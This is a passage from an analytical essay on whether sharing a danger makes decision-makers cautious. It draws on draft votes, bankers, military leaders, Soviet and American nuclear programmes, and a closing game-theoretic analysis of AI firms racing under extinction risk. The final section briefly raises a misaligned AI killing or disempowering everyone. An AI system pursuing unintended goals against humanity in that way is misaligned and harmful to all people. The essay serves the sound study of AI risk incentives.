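*Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site* has since studied cancer near the creek, in Missouri, among 5,361 people who had donated baby teeth as children. Their parents had sent in the teeth to help measure fallout from distant tests and did not know about the waste nearby.

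### Victim assistance under the 2017 treaty

In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Survivors of nuclear tests and of the atomic bombings helped campaign for it. Under Article 6, a member state must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people in its jurisdiction harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and must take steps to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 requires members that can help affected states to do so, and gives any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to assist.

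No country with nuclear weapons has joined, so the last of these duties does not bind the governments that did the testing. The first duty falls on the countries where the bombs went off. Kiribati, which includes Christmas Island, is one of the poorest countries in the Pacific and would have to care for people harmed by British and American tests. This arrangement is practical because a government is best placed to run clinics on its own territory and keeps control over what happens there, but it works only if somebody else pays. Pollen and colleagues argue that the testing states are primarily responsible for providing money and technical help and for releasing their secret records.

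Kazakhstan and Kiribati have led the members' work on a voluntary international trust fund. At their March 2025 meeting, the members still had not agreed to set one up, and they left the decision to a review conference scheduled to begin on 30 November 2026.

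## What studies find when decision-makers share the risk

People exposed to weapons tests usually gained influence only after the harm had begun. Putting the decision-maker in danger too is a more direct way to raise θ, the share of harm felt by the decision-maker. Immanuel Kant argued as early as 1795 that a ruler who can go to war without giving up banquets or hunts will do so lightly.

Testing whether sharing a risk changes people's decisions is difficult because those who share a danger usually differ in other ways from those who don't. The best studies use cases where something close to chance put some decision-makers at risk and spared others.

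### Legislators with sons of draft age

The strongest evidence comes from the US Congress. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) collected votes on conscription from 1917 to 1974, a period that covers both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They traced the families of 2,287 senators and representatives through census records and obituaries, and compared legislators who had a son of draft age with those who had a daughter of the same age.

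Legislators with daughters make a good control group for those with sons because the draft took only men and parents do not choose a child's sex. The two groups should therefore differ only in the danger to their child. The researchers found no significant differences between them in party, chamber, age, terms served or income. Both groups were parents of young people, so a general sympathy for the young would affect both.

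Raising daughters may itself change a legislator's politics, since earlier research had found that members of Congress with more daughters vote more liberally. McGuirk and colleagues therefore compared legislators who had the same number of sons and the same number of children but differed in which of those children were of draft age.

Legislators with a draft-age son supported conscription in 56 percent of votes, compared with 63 percent for those with only a draft-age daughter. After adjustments, the gap was between 7 and 11 percentage points. Belonging to the president's party raised support for conscription by about as much. The two groups did not differ on votes unrelated to the draft.

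The researchers ran a second test using the upper age limit for the draft. Among legislators with one son, support for conscription was 18.8 points higher when the son was just over the limit than when he was just under it. Legislators with one daughter showed no such jump. Proposed limits ranged from 25 to 45, so a legislator's son could be at risk in one vote and not in the next.

Among the same legislators followed over time, support for conscription was about 12.5 points higher a year after a legislator's youngest son became too old for the draft than a year before. Most of the effect seems to have come from concern for their own sons. If having a son at risk had taught legislators how much war harms everyone's sons, they should have kept opposing the draft after their own could no longer be called up.

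The control group also faced some risk, because a daughter's husband could be drafted. Legislators with daughters but no sons supported conscription in 61 percent of votes when a daughter was of draft age, compared with 67 percent when none was. The true effect of having a family member at risk is therefore probably larger than 7 to 11 points. The researchers could judge which side favored the draft in only 140 of 232 votes. When they instead used the positions of well-known hawks and doves, the overall result was similar, but the effect on the votes they had been unable to classify was smaller and could have been due to chance.

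An 11-point shift means that, on balance, about one exposed legislator in nine changed sides. That can change outcomes, because Congress often decides things by narrow margins. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had had a child at risk, supporters of conscription would have lost 30 of the 88 votes they won. One of the 30 was the Senate's 1970 rejection of a measure that would have effectively ended the draft. The estimate assumes that legislators without sons would have reacted like those with sons.

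These findings don't show that the exposed legislators made better decisions. In August 1941 the House voted by a margin of one to keep drafted soldiers in service for another 18 months. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. If a few more representatives had had sons in danger, the House might have sent much of the army home. Parents can give their own child's life far more weight than a stranger's, so sharing a risk can produce too much caution as well as too little.

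### New England bankers and their wives' property

In nineteenth-century New England, two men running similar banks could face very different losses if their banks failed, because of when they had married. Under the old law, a husband's creditors could generally reach property his wife had brought to the marriage. New state laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the law passed.

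Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study banks from 1867 to 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Men who married later were often younger, and perhaps bolder or less experienced, but age alone would not explain why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Those bankers may have differed in other ways, such as having married into richer families. The evidence is good but a little weaker than the evidence from Congress, because men choose when and whom they marry.

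There is no sign that the more cautious bankers held back useful investment, though the evidence covers only one technology. The Cato Institute's *For Richer, for Poorer* examines about 1,000 firms from the 1870 manufacturing census. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam power, which was expensive to install, but whether the local bank presidents had married before or after the law made no difference.

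### Bank chiefs in 2008

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested whether the chief executives with the largest stakes in their banks came through the 2008 financial crisis best, as they should have if the risk of losing their own money always made bankers careful. The study covered 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held $35.6 million in the bank's shares and options, and the median stake was about eight times the executive's annual pay.

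The researchers measured each bank chief executive's stake by how many dollars the executive would gain if the share price rose by 1 percent. After allowing for the bank's size and earlier performance, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the stake was associated with shareholder returns 9.6 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008. When they instead measured the stake as the percentage of the bank the chief executive owned, they found no significant link with returns. They found no sign with either measure that larger stakes had protected the banks.

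The chief executives also lost heavily. Their average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median about $5.1 million, and their options lost value too. James Cayne of Bear Stearns entered the crisis with a stake worth more than $1 billion. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of any of them hedging against a fall in the price, which suggests they did not expect a crash.

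The study does not show that large stakes caused the poor results. The stakes were not randomly assigned, and a chief executive who believed strongly in the bank's strategy might have both kept more shares and pursued the strategy harder.

Under a rival explanation, which Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the managerial incentives hypothesis, pay schemes rewarded executives for taking excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. The chief executives' large losses do not rule this out. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that executives had received large amounts of cash from bonuses and share sales. An executive who has already collected several years of such payments can lose $30 million and still be better off than a more cautious one.

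Large stakes also aligned the chiefs with their shareholders, whose interests differ from the public's. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while depositors, deposit insurers and taxpayers bear much of the remaining loss. A risk can therefore be worth taking for shareholders even when it is a bad bet for everyone else. The New England bankers stood to lose other property as well as their investment in the bank, which may be one reason liability made them more careful.

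### Leaders who had seen combat

Heads of state rarely face enemy fire, but some did when they were young. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) gathered the military histories of more than 2,500 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004 and examined which of them started militarized disputes (threats or uses of force against another state) through 2001.

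| Leader's background | Estimated chance of starting a dispute in a given year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel with military service but no combat | 24% |

Horowitz told the University of Pennsylvania that leaders who had been socialized by the military "without facing the risk of death" were very conflict-prone in office. The table supports this. It also shows that leaders who had fought were about as likely to start a dispute as those who had never served. Combat therefore seems only to offset whatever in military life makes leaders readier to use force, not to make them unusually peaceful.

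In autocracies and military regimes, leaders who had seen combat started more disputes. Horowitz and Stam argue that such regimes tend to promote people who learned from war that force works. They cite Adolf Hitler, a front-line soldier in the First World War, as one example. Former rebels had also run great personal risks, and those who had won were more than 50 percent more likely to start a war once in office. The data exclude rebels who died in their rebellions.

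Research on other groups is similarly mixed. Horowitz and Stam cite a survey of Americans who finished high school in 1965, in which those who went to Vietnam were later more skeptical of an active foreign policy than those who served elsewhere. PsyPost's *The more combat experiences that veterans endure the less hawkish* describes a similar pattern among veterans, although the researcher could not tell whether "witnessing" combat meant seeing it or hearing about it. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, found the reverse among militant groups, whose predicted number of attacks more than doubled when the leader had combat experience. That may reflect skill more than eagerness, since someone who has fought before knows how to organize an attack.

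These studies are more useful for judging whether experiencing a danger changes how people assess it later than for judging the effects of sharing a risk, since a president who fought at 20 will not be in combat at 60. The effect of experience seems to depend on what people learned from it.

### Choosing for oneself and for someone else

Psychologists have tested the simpler question of whether people take different risks for others than for themselves. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, combined many such experiments and found a small average difference of 0.10 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, an observer comparing one person who chose for someone else with another who chose for themselves could correctly guess which took more risk about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019),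 in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, found no overall difference across 49 studies with 7,576 participants.

Effects vary between situations in ways the averages don't show. Polman and Wu found effects of 0.66 to 0.78 standard deviations in some studies that used imagined high-stakes scenarios. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) reports that people may be more careful with others' physical safety than with their own.

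Most of these studies used students or other members of the public. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, tested people who make decisions for others at work. The 1,337 participants in Norway included financial advisers, local government managers and hospital managers. In four experiments, they chose between a safe and a risky option for themselves, or for a client or colleague, in scenarios about pensions, layoffs and salary negotiations. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between choices for oneself and for others in how much risk participants took, how much they relied on intuition or how much emotion they felt. Each experiment was large enough to detect the big effects that Polman and Wu had found in similar scenarios, but too small to detect the average effect they had found.

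Sharing a risk may still make a difference despite these findings. In the experiments, people who chose a gamble for a colleague gained nothing from it themselves, whereas an official who accepts fallout on a distant town gets a weapon on schedule. The experiments suggest that people are not naturally reckless with other people's welfare, so when officials are reckless, the conflict of interest is a more likely cause.

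### Four conditions

Three of the studies compare decision-makers who had more of their own to lose with those who had less. The legislators and the New England bankers were more cautious when they had more to lose, but the modern bank chiefs were not. The difference could depend on whether people believe the danger is real, whether they can avoid it by acting alone, how soon it comes, and what they gain by taking the risk.

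A simple formula shows how the conditions work together. Suppose someone cares only about their own losses. They will give up a gain *G* to avoid a danger only if

*G* < *p* × *a* × *d* × *L*.

Here *L* is what decision-makers would lose, *p* is how likely they think the loss is, and *a* is the fraction of the danger that their own action would remove. The weight they give to a future loss is *d*, which ranges from 0 if they ignore the loss to 1 if it feels immediate. Because the terms are multiplied, even an enormous personal loss has little influence if any of the other three terms is close to zero.

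Suppose a bank chief has the median stake of $35.6 million and the median annual pay of $2.5 million, and caution would cost one year's pay but remove all danger of losing the stake. Caution is then worthwhile if the chief thinks the chance of losing the whole stake is above 7 percent. If rivals' behavior lets caution remove only half the danger, the threshold rises to 14 percent. If the chief also gives future losses half weight, it rises to 28 percent. Few chiefs in 2006 can have thought the danger was anywhere near that large.

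| | Legislators with draft-age sons | New England bankers with full liability | Bank chiefs with large stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the danger | High; the country was at war | Probably high; banks had failed before | Apparently low |
| Power to avoid it alone | Low; one vote among many | High; they controlled the bank's lending | Partial; investors might punish slow growth |
| Delay | Short | Up to a few years | Unknown to them |
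| Gain from running it | Usually small | Profits on risky loans | High pay and a rising share price |
| Effect of having more to lose | Less support for the draft | Safer banks | No safer, perhaps worse |

The evidence is strongest for belief. The modern chiefs had plenty to lose, and their failure to sell suggests that they did not expect to lose it. The evidence on acting alone is less clear, because the legislators' votes changed even though a single vote seldom decides the outcome. This can still fit the formula, because voting against the draft usually did a legislator little harm. It sometimes carried a political risk, though. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election.

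None of the studies varied only the delay before harm appears. The reasons for including delay come mostly from other sources, such as the military planner who in 1950 dismissed a soldier's cancer 20 years later as insignificant. Comparing three groups of decision-makers also cannot establish which of the four conditions matters most, especially when the groups differ on several at once.

### Familiar risks and an unprecedented catastrophe

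Legislators had a good idea of how deadly the draft could be. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 percent of those who served in these wars died, or 0.2 percent of all the men who registered. The risk was small, but newspapers printed the names of the dead. By contrast, an unprecedented catastrophe has no past death rate, so people have to estimate its probability from arguments, and someone who wants to go ahead can usually find an argument for a low number.

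The 2008 crisis is probably the closest match among these studies, although it was not really unprecedented. Banks had not lost money on that scale since the Great Depression, so hardly any bank chief had lived through such losses as a banker. Bankers in the 1870s could watch other banks fail and adjust, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that left no survivors.

On the other hand, the personal stakes would be much higher. In the draft study, a 0.2 percent chance of losing a son shifted votes by several points. A legislator who believed that a program had a 10 percent chance of killing their whole family would presumably react far more strongly. The draft study may well understate how much sharing a risk affects people who are convinced of the danger and able to stop it.

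Even when decision-makers share the risk, self-interest would not make their caution proportional to the harm. Suppose someone would accept a 1 percent chance of death in exchange for wealth or a place in history. If the same event would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths. The person's own loss is the same whether the event kills ten people or everyone. The rest of the caution would have to come from concern for others, as it would if the decision-maker were safe.

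It also matters whether people chose to share the risk. Legislators did not choose whether to have sons or daughters, so those with a child at risk included both worriers and optimists. The bank chiefs held most of their shares and options voluntarily, and a chief who feared a crash could have sold. When people are free to leave a dangerous program, those who believe in the danger are more likely to go. Those who stay fully share the risk, but they are less likely than those who left to think it is real.

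## Weapons leaders who shared the danger

A few people who ran weapons programs risked their lives on their own decisions. There are too few of them for the kind of comparison researchers made with legislators and bankers, but their cases help show when personal danger makes someone careful and when it doesn't.

### Nedelin beside the missile

In October 1960 Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, was overseeing the first test launch of the R-16 intercontinental missile. He and the missile's designer, Mikhail Yangel, hoped to present Khrushchev with a successful launch by 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened from documents and witnesses' accounts.

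Crews fueled the missile on 23 October. Everyone without a job there should then have left, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. Later that day a faulty control panel burst the wrong seals, so the missile could remain fueled for only two days. The crews had no procedure for draining the corrosive propellant, and doing so would have made the missile unusable for another attempt. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the test range, said his team proposed draining it anyway but was refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that nobody would have time for such things in a nuclear war.

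The next day the Kremlin called at least twice to ask when the missile would fly. Officials had a viewing terrace 800 meters away, but after another delay Nedelin went to the pad and sat in a chair 15 to 20 meters from the missile while technicians worked on it. About half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a switch that controlled the startup order of the onboard systems. The batteries were already on, so the reset fired the second-stage engine, which burned through the fuel tank below it. Yangel survived the explosion because he had gone for a cigarette. It killed Nedelin and, by RussianSpaceWeb's count, 91 others. The Space Review gives estimates from 60 to 150 deaths.

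The official inquiry found that the managers had been too confident in the missile. Nedelin is unlikely to have sat beside it if he had expected an explosion. His presence made the pad more dangerous, because Gerchik could not enforce the safety rules against Nedelin, his superior, and Nedelin's subordinates followed him there.

It is unclear how much Nedelin feared punishment for failure. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the inquiry, said it would punish nobody because the guilty had been punished already. Nedelin could not have counted on such leniency, but he had a more immediate reason to continue. Stopping would certainly have meant losing the missile and probably missing the deadline, while an explosion must have seemed unlikely. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* describes him as the man who caused the accident. The inquiry instead blamed a design flaw in the control system, which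 caused the engine to fire. Some 250 people were nearby at the time, partly because of Nedelin's haste.

### Kurchatov and the damaged fuel

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, understood the danger he faced much better than Nedelin did. In January 1949 leaking tubes forced the first reactor at the Mayak plutonium plant to shut down. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* describes the choice that followed. The safe option was to drop the fuel into the water basin under the reactor and process it gradually, but this would have damaged many of the uranium blocks, and the country did not have enough fresh uranium to reload the reactor. The alternative was to pull out all 39,000 blocks, sort them by hand and reuse the good ones. Kurchatov, Lavrentiy Beria and two other officials chose this option.

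The work took 39 days. Kurchatov went into the reactor hall first and examined blocks himself, since only he had experience of the task. Efim Slavsky, the reactor's chief engineer, later wrote that only Kurchatov knew of the danger. Medvedev guesses that Kurchatov worked two or three six-hour shifts at most. A film badge in the plant's museum recorded 42 roentgens for Kurchatov in a single day, more than the plant's limit for a year. He died in 1960 at 57. Medvedev believes that radiation shortened his life, which is plausible but impossible to prove. Prisoners did most of the sorting, and their doses and later illnesses are unknown.

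Kurchatov had more to fear from failure than Nedelin did, because he answered to Stalin and Beria. According to a possibly invented story, Beria reserved the highest awards after the first Soviet test for the people he would have shot if it had failed. If refusing to save the uranium carried a 10 percent chance of execution, a purely selfish person would have accepted any smaller risk of fatal radiation. Kurchatov may also have believed that the country urgently needed the bomb, which would have led him to the same choice.

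George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work at Los Alamos, took a similar risk shortly before the Trinity test. Carr (2021) recounts in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that some of the explosive blocks had air pockets. Kistiakowsky spent most of a night opening the pockets with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive, because he did not want to ask others to do an untried job. He and Kurchatov both took on some of the danger of work they considered necessary, which was fairer to their subordinates but did not make the work safer.

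### Rickover's sea trials

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program for three decades, is probably the best-known leader who shared a danger and was careful about it. He went on the first sea trials of nearly every American nuclear submarine, starting with the Nautilus in 1955, so the shipyards knew he would be aboard. He said he wanted reactors safe enough for his own son to operate. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident.

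Hyman Rickover's presence on sea trials probably explains only a little of the US Navy's reactor safety record. He also controlled the reactor designs, interviewed the officers who would run the reactors and could reject faulty parts, so he had unusual power to reduce the danger. Anatoly Alexandrov, the scientific head of the Soviet naval reactor program, was aboard the first Soviet nuclear submarine when it first ran on nuclear power in 1958, but Soviet submarines still had several serious reactor accidents, including one in 1961 that killed eight sailors within weeks.

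A burst seawater pipe could have killed Rickover on a trial as easily as a faulty reactor, but he had little authority over the parts of a submarine outside the reactor plant. In 1963 the Thresher sank during trials with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failed.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley, California, to discuss bomb designs. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller pointed out that a bomb would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere had burned. This would have been a shared catastrophe, one that harms the decision-maker along with everyone else.

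Oppenheimer reported to a superior, Arthur Compton, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). The physicists immediately did further calculations and convinced themselves that it could not happen.

The question depends on two rates. Fusion heats the air, but the electrons in very hot air give off radiation, which escapes and cools it. The reaction can spread only if

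energy gained from fusion > energy lost to radiation.

Three of the project's scientists wrote up the argument in 1946. Wherever they were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case, such as a rate of fusion far higher than was likely. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was smallest at more than 100 billion degrees, where losses were 1.6 times the gains.

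No bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature, so that thin margin is less worrying than it looks. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 meters. In a smaller region, the particles released by fusion would escape before heating the air around them. Heating just the nuclei in that much air would take about 18,000 megatons, more than 800,000 times the energy of the Trinity explosion.

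Many accounts nevertheless put the risk at three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces this figure to a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck, Compton said that the calculated chance was slightly below this figure and that he would have stopped the project if it had been above it. Bethe replied in the 1970s that there had never been any such probability because ignition was impossible. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that the figure can't be derived from any estimate in the scientists' analysis, so Buck or Compton was probably mistaken.

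Ord criticizes how the physicists checked their answer. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the physicists had reasons to want the bomb to be safe to build. He suggests a separate team should have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead. He cites the designers' mistake about lithium in the Castle Bravo test as evidence that such experts could get important calculations wrong.

Bravo's designers got its yield wrong because they overlooked a reaction. Their error was tiny compared with the shortfall in energy that made ignition impossible, but a large margin on the known reactions does not protect against an unknown one. The three scientists themselves thought further work was highly desirable.

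German physicists worried about a runaway reaction too. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler was not pleased, but he joked about scientists setting the globe on fire and said he would not live to see it. If Speer's account is accurate, Hitler knew the danger could destroy the world but thought it was too far off to affect him.

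### Ignition compared with fallout

Fallout from Trinity threatened the ranchers downwind much more than it threatened the people who built the bomb. Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025) reprints part of General Groves's memoir, in which he says no one paid attention to fallout until about six months before the test.

| | Ignition of the atmosphere | Fallout from Trinity |
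|---|---|---|
| First serious attention | Three years before the test | About six months before the test |
| People at risk | Everyone | Mainly people downwind |
| Main work | Calculations by a few physicists | A rehearsal explosion, radiation monitors and an evacuation unit |
| Planned response to a bad result | Give up the bomb, according to Compton | Evacuate people after the explosion |

Fallout received far more labor and equipment. In May 1945 the scientists exploded about 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material to see how the material would spread, and the evacuation unit had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles. But the planners treated fallout mostly as something to deal with afterwards. A month before the atomic test, Hirschfelder and Magee warned in *Danger from Active Material Falling from Cloud* (1945) that contaminated dust could force the evacuation of nearby towns. About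 a week later, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose.

The safety plan advised project staff not to accept more than 5 roentgens in one exposure. Oppenheimer approved evacuating residents only if their total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The planners also overlooked some families, including one that lived near a place later called "Hot Canyon."

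On the morning of the Trinity test, Groves and Oppenheimer waited 90 minutes for better weather because rain would have brought down heavy fallout close to the site. They waited even though more people would be awake to see the flash. But Groves would not postpone the test to another day, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin and needed to know whether the bomb worked. Oppenheimer watched from a bunker about nine kilometers south of the explosion and Groves from a camp farther away, while the fallout went northeast.

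Fear for their own lives could explain why the scientists took ignition so seriously, but someone who valued every life equally would also have worried more about the end of the world than about fallout on a few ranches. Ignition also took much less effort to check. A few physicists did the check in a short time in 1942, when there was no bomb to delay, and it grew out of work on fusion that they were already doing.

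The scientists also seem to have underestimated radiation. Carr reports that in October 1945 some of them took their wives to see the Trinity crater, and a few took children. Parts of the crater were still giving off up to 7 roentgens an hour in September. The scientists would hardly have taken their families there if they had thought such doses dangerous, so indifference to the ranchers cannot be the whole explanation.

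Cost and timing probably explain much of the difference, so the ignition episode is only weak evidence that people are more careful about dangers they share.

### Leaders in a nuclear war

A nuclear war would endanger the leaders who started it, but some of them could hope to survive. By 1962 the US government had built a secret bunker for Congress beneath a hotel in West Virginia. The drive from Washington took several hours, but a Soviet missile would have arrived in about half an hour, so the bunker might have made legislators feel safer without protecting them from a surprise attack. It also had no places for their families. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, told The Washington Post that he lost interest when he heard that his wife could not come.

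In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed a way to make nuclear war feel less distant. Surgeons would implant the launch codes next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher knife and accompany the president everywhere. To launch the missiles, the president would first have to kill the volunteer. Fisher wrote that friends in the Pentagon were horrified, because having to kill someone might distort the president's judgment and stop them from ever giving the order.

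Fisher's friends had a point about deterrence, because an enemy who thought the president could not bring himself to kill the volunteer might be more willing to attack. But their objection also implies that one death at close range might influence a president more than millions of deaths far away. The proposal would add nothing to the president's danger and almost nothing to the total harm, but it would make the harm harder to ignore. No government has tried it, so it provides no evidence of how people would actually react.

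### Biological weapons

Biological weapons can infect the people who use them, and some scholars think this helps explain why governments have rarely used them. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) repeat the argument in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The argument is more convincing for a contagious disease like smallpox than for anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person.

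Biological weapons may infect soldiers rather than the leaders who ordered their use. In 1942, Japanese troops in eastern China advanced into areas that their own army had deliberately contaminated. A captured soldier later said that about 1,700 of them had died. The Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon for years, even though an outbreak could have spread to its own people.

Other reasons probably mattered at least as much. Biological weapons are slow and hard to aim, the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war, and countries with nuclear weapons had less need for them. The United States gave up its offensive program in 1969, partly because officials saw little military value in it.

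### Why famous cases mislead

Writers remember Nedelin because he died and Rickover because his program succeeded. They would probably not have written about a commander who stood too close to a missile that launched normally, or about one who stayed in the bunker. Ord says his own list of people who influenced the atomic bomb is similarly biased toward those whose actions were easy to observe and turned out to have large effects.

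An example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that half of the leaders who work close to dangerous equipment are careful and half are careless, and that a disaster strikes 1 percent of the careful ones and 10 percent of the careless ones. On average, careless leaders would account for ten of every eleven disasters. Anyone who studied only the disasters would conclude that leaders who share a danger are nearly always careless.

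Survivorship bias in the historical record is even stronger for catastrophes that would also kill the decision-makers. If physicists had been wrong in 1942 that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have survived the Trinity test to record the error.

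## Why AI developers may take risks that would kill them too

Lewis Strauss could approve a nuclear test in Nevada knowing that the fallout would land on other people, but developers of advanced AI may be exposed to the risks they create. If a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) killed or disempowered everyone, its developers would be among the victims. Physicists worried about a similarly shared catastrophe in 1942, when they considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

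Optimists argue that AI developers' interests already match the public's because developers don't want to die either. On this view, a company that sees a serious danger will slow down even if no law requires it. Company leaders do at least acknowledge the danger publicly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

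### What selfish people would pay for safety

The economist Charles Jones gives the optimists some support in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which counts only people already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than average annual economic output per person, about $85,000.

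How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. An effectiveness of 0.01 means 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent. With that figure, a 1 percent risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP. In Jones's fuller baseline, spending can remove up to half of a 1 percent risk over ten years, and the optimal amount is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

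Jones's model has a single decision-maker who stands for the whole population, but a real company pays the full cost of its caution while other people get nearly all of the benefit. A founder who valued their life at $1 billion would pay $10 million to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction. If each American valued the same reduction at $100,000, it would be worth about $34 trillion to Americans as a whole. So θ, the share of the harm that the decision-maker feels, can be close to zero even for someone who would die in the catastrophe. The total harm is so large that even a tiny share of it justifies cheap precautions, but that share may not justify giving up a lead over a rival.

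### A race between two firms

A hypothetical race shows how a rival changes a developer's incentives. Two firms compete to build a powerful AI, and winning is worth 100 if no catastrophe follows. If one does, both firms lose *D*. The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if the winner worked carefully and 15 percent if it hurried. If both firms work the same way, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 80 percent of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe is 13 percent.

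| Firm | Rival | Risk | Firm's expected payoff | *D* = 200 | *D* = 300 | *D* = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 47.5 − 0.05*D* | 37.5 | 32.5 | −12.5 |
| Hurries | Careful | 13% | 68 − 0.13*D* | 42 | 29 | −88 |
| Careful | Hurries | 13% | 19 − 0.13*D* | −7 | −20 | −137 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 15% | 42.5 − 0.15*D* | 12.5 | −2.5 | −137.5 |
| Stays out | Hurries | 15% | −0.15*D* | −30 | −45 | −180 |

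At *D* = 200, each firm does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 12.5 each. They would get 37.5 each if both were careful. A situation like this, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off, is called a prisoner's dilemma.

Above about *D* = 256, a firm whose rival is careful does better by being careful too. It is then stable for both firms to be careful, but also for both to rush, so each has to guess which outcome its rival expects. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the real race a prisoner's dilemma, while *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* rejects that label. The distinction matters in practice because firms in a prisoner's dilemma need somebody to enforce a deal, whereas firms above that threshold mainly need good evidence that the other will keep to it.

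Being careful is a firm's better choice, whatever its rival does, only when *D* exceeds 1,175. The threshold is so high because, when the rival hurries, one firm's caution lowers the risk only from 15 percent to 13, and the careful firm loses most of its chance of winning. Even if both firms are careful, the project's payoff turns negative once *D* passes 950, before it reaches that threshold.

A leader with *D* = 200 would accept up to a one-in-three chance of catastrophe if victory were otherwise certain, while a leader with *D* = 1,175 would accept up to about an 8 percent chance.

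A little concern for strangers would seem enough to make the leaders careful. Suppose that *D* = 200 reflects a leader's own death, and that the leader gives each of eight billion other lives a billionth of the weight of their own. The other lives then add 1,600, and *D* rises to 1,800. Few people's concern adds up this way, but the arithmetic suggests that selfishness alone does not fully explain recklessness.

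Underestimating the risks could do more damage. If the leader thinks both risks are a tenth as large as they are, the leader will prefer to hurry, even against a careful rival, until *D* reaches about 3,600. Many experts take the risk seriously. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But the researchers who worry most may not decide how fast a company moves.

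### Racing at a loss

At *D* = 300, if both firms hurry, each has an expected payoff of −2.5, so both would be better off if neither took part. A firm that drops out alone does much worse, at −45, because it gives up its chance of the prize but still faces the danger.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same pattern in a fuller model. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a public policy school, that firms that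 a catastrophe would affect whether or not they race "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

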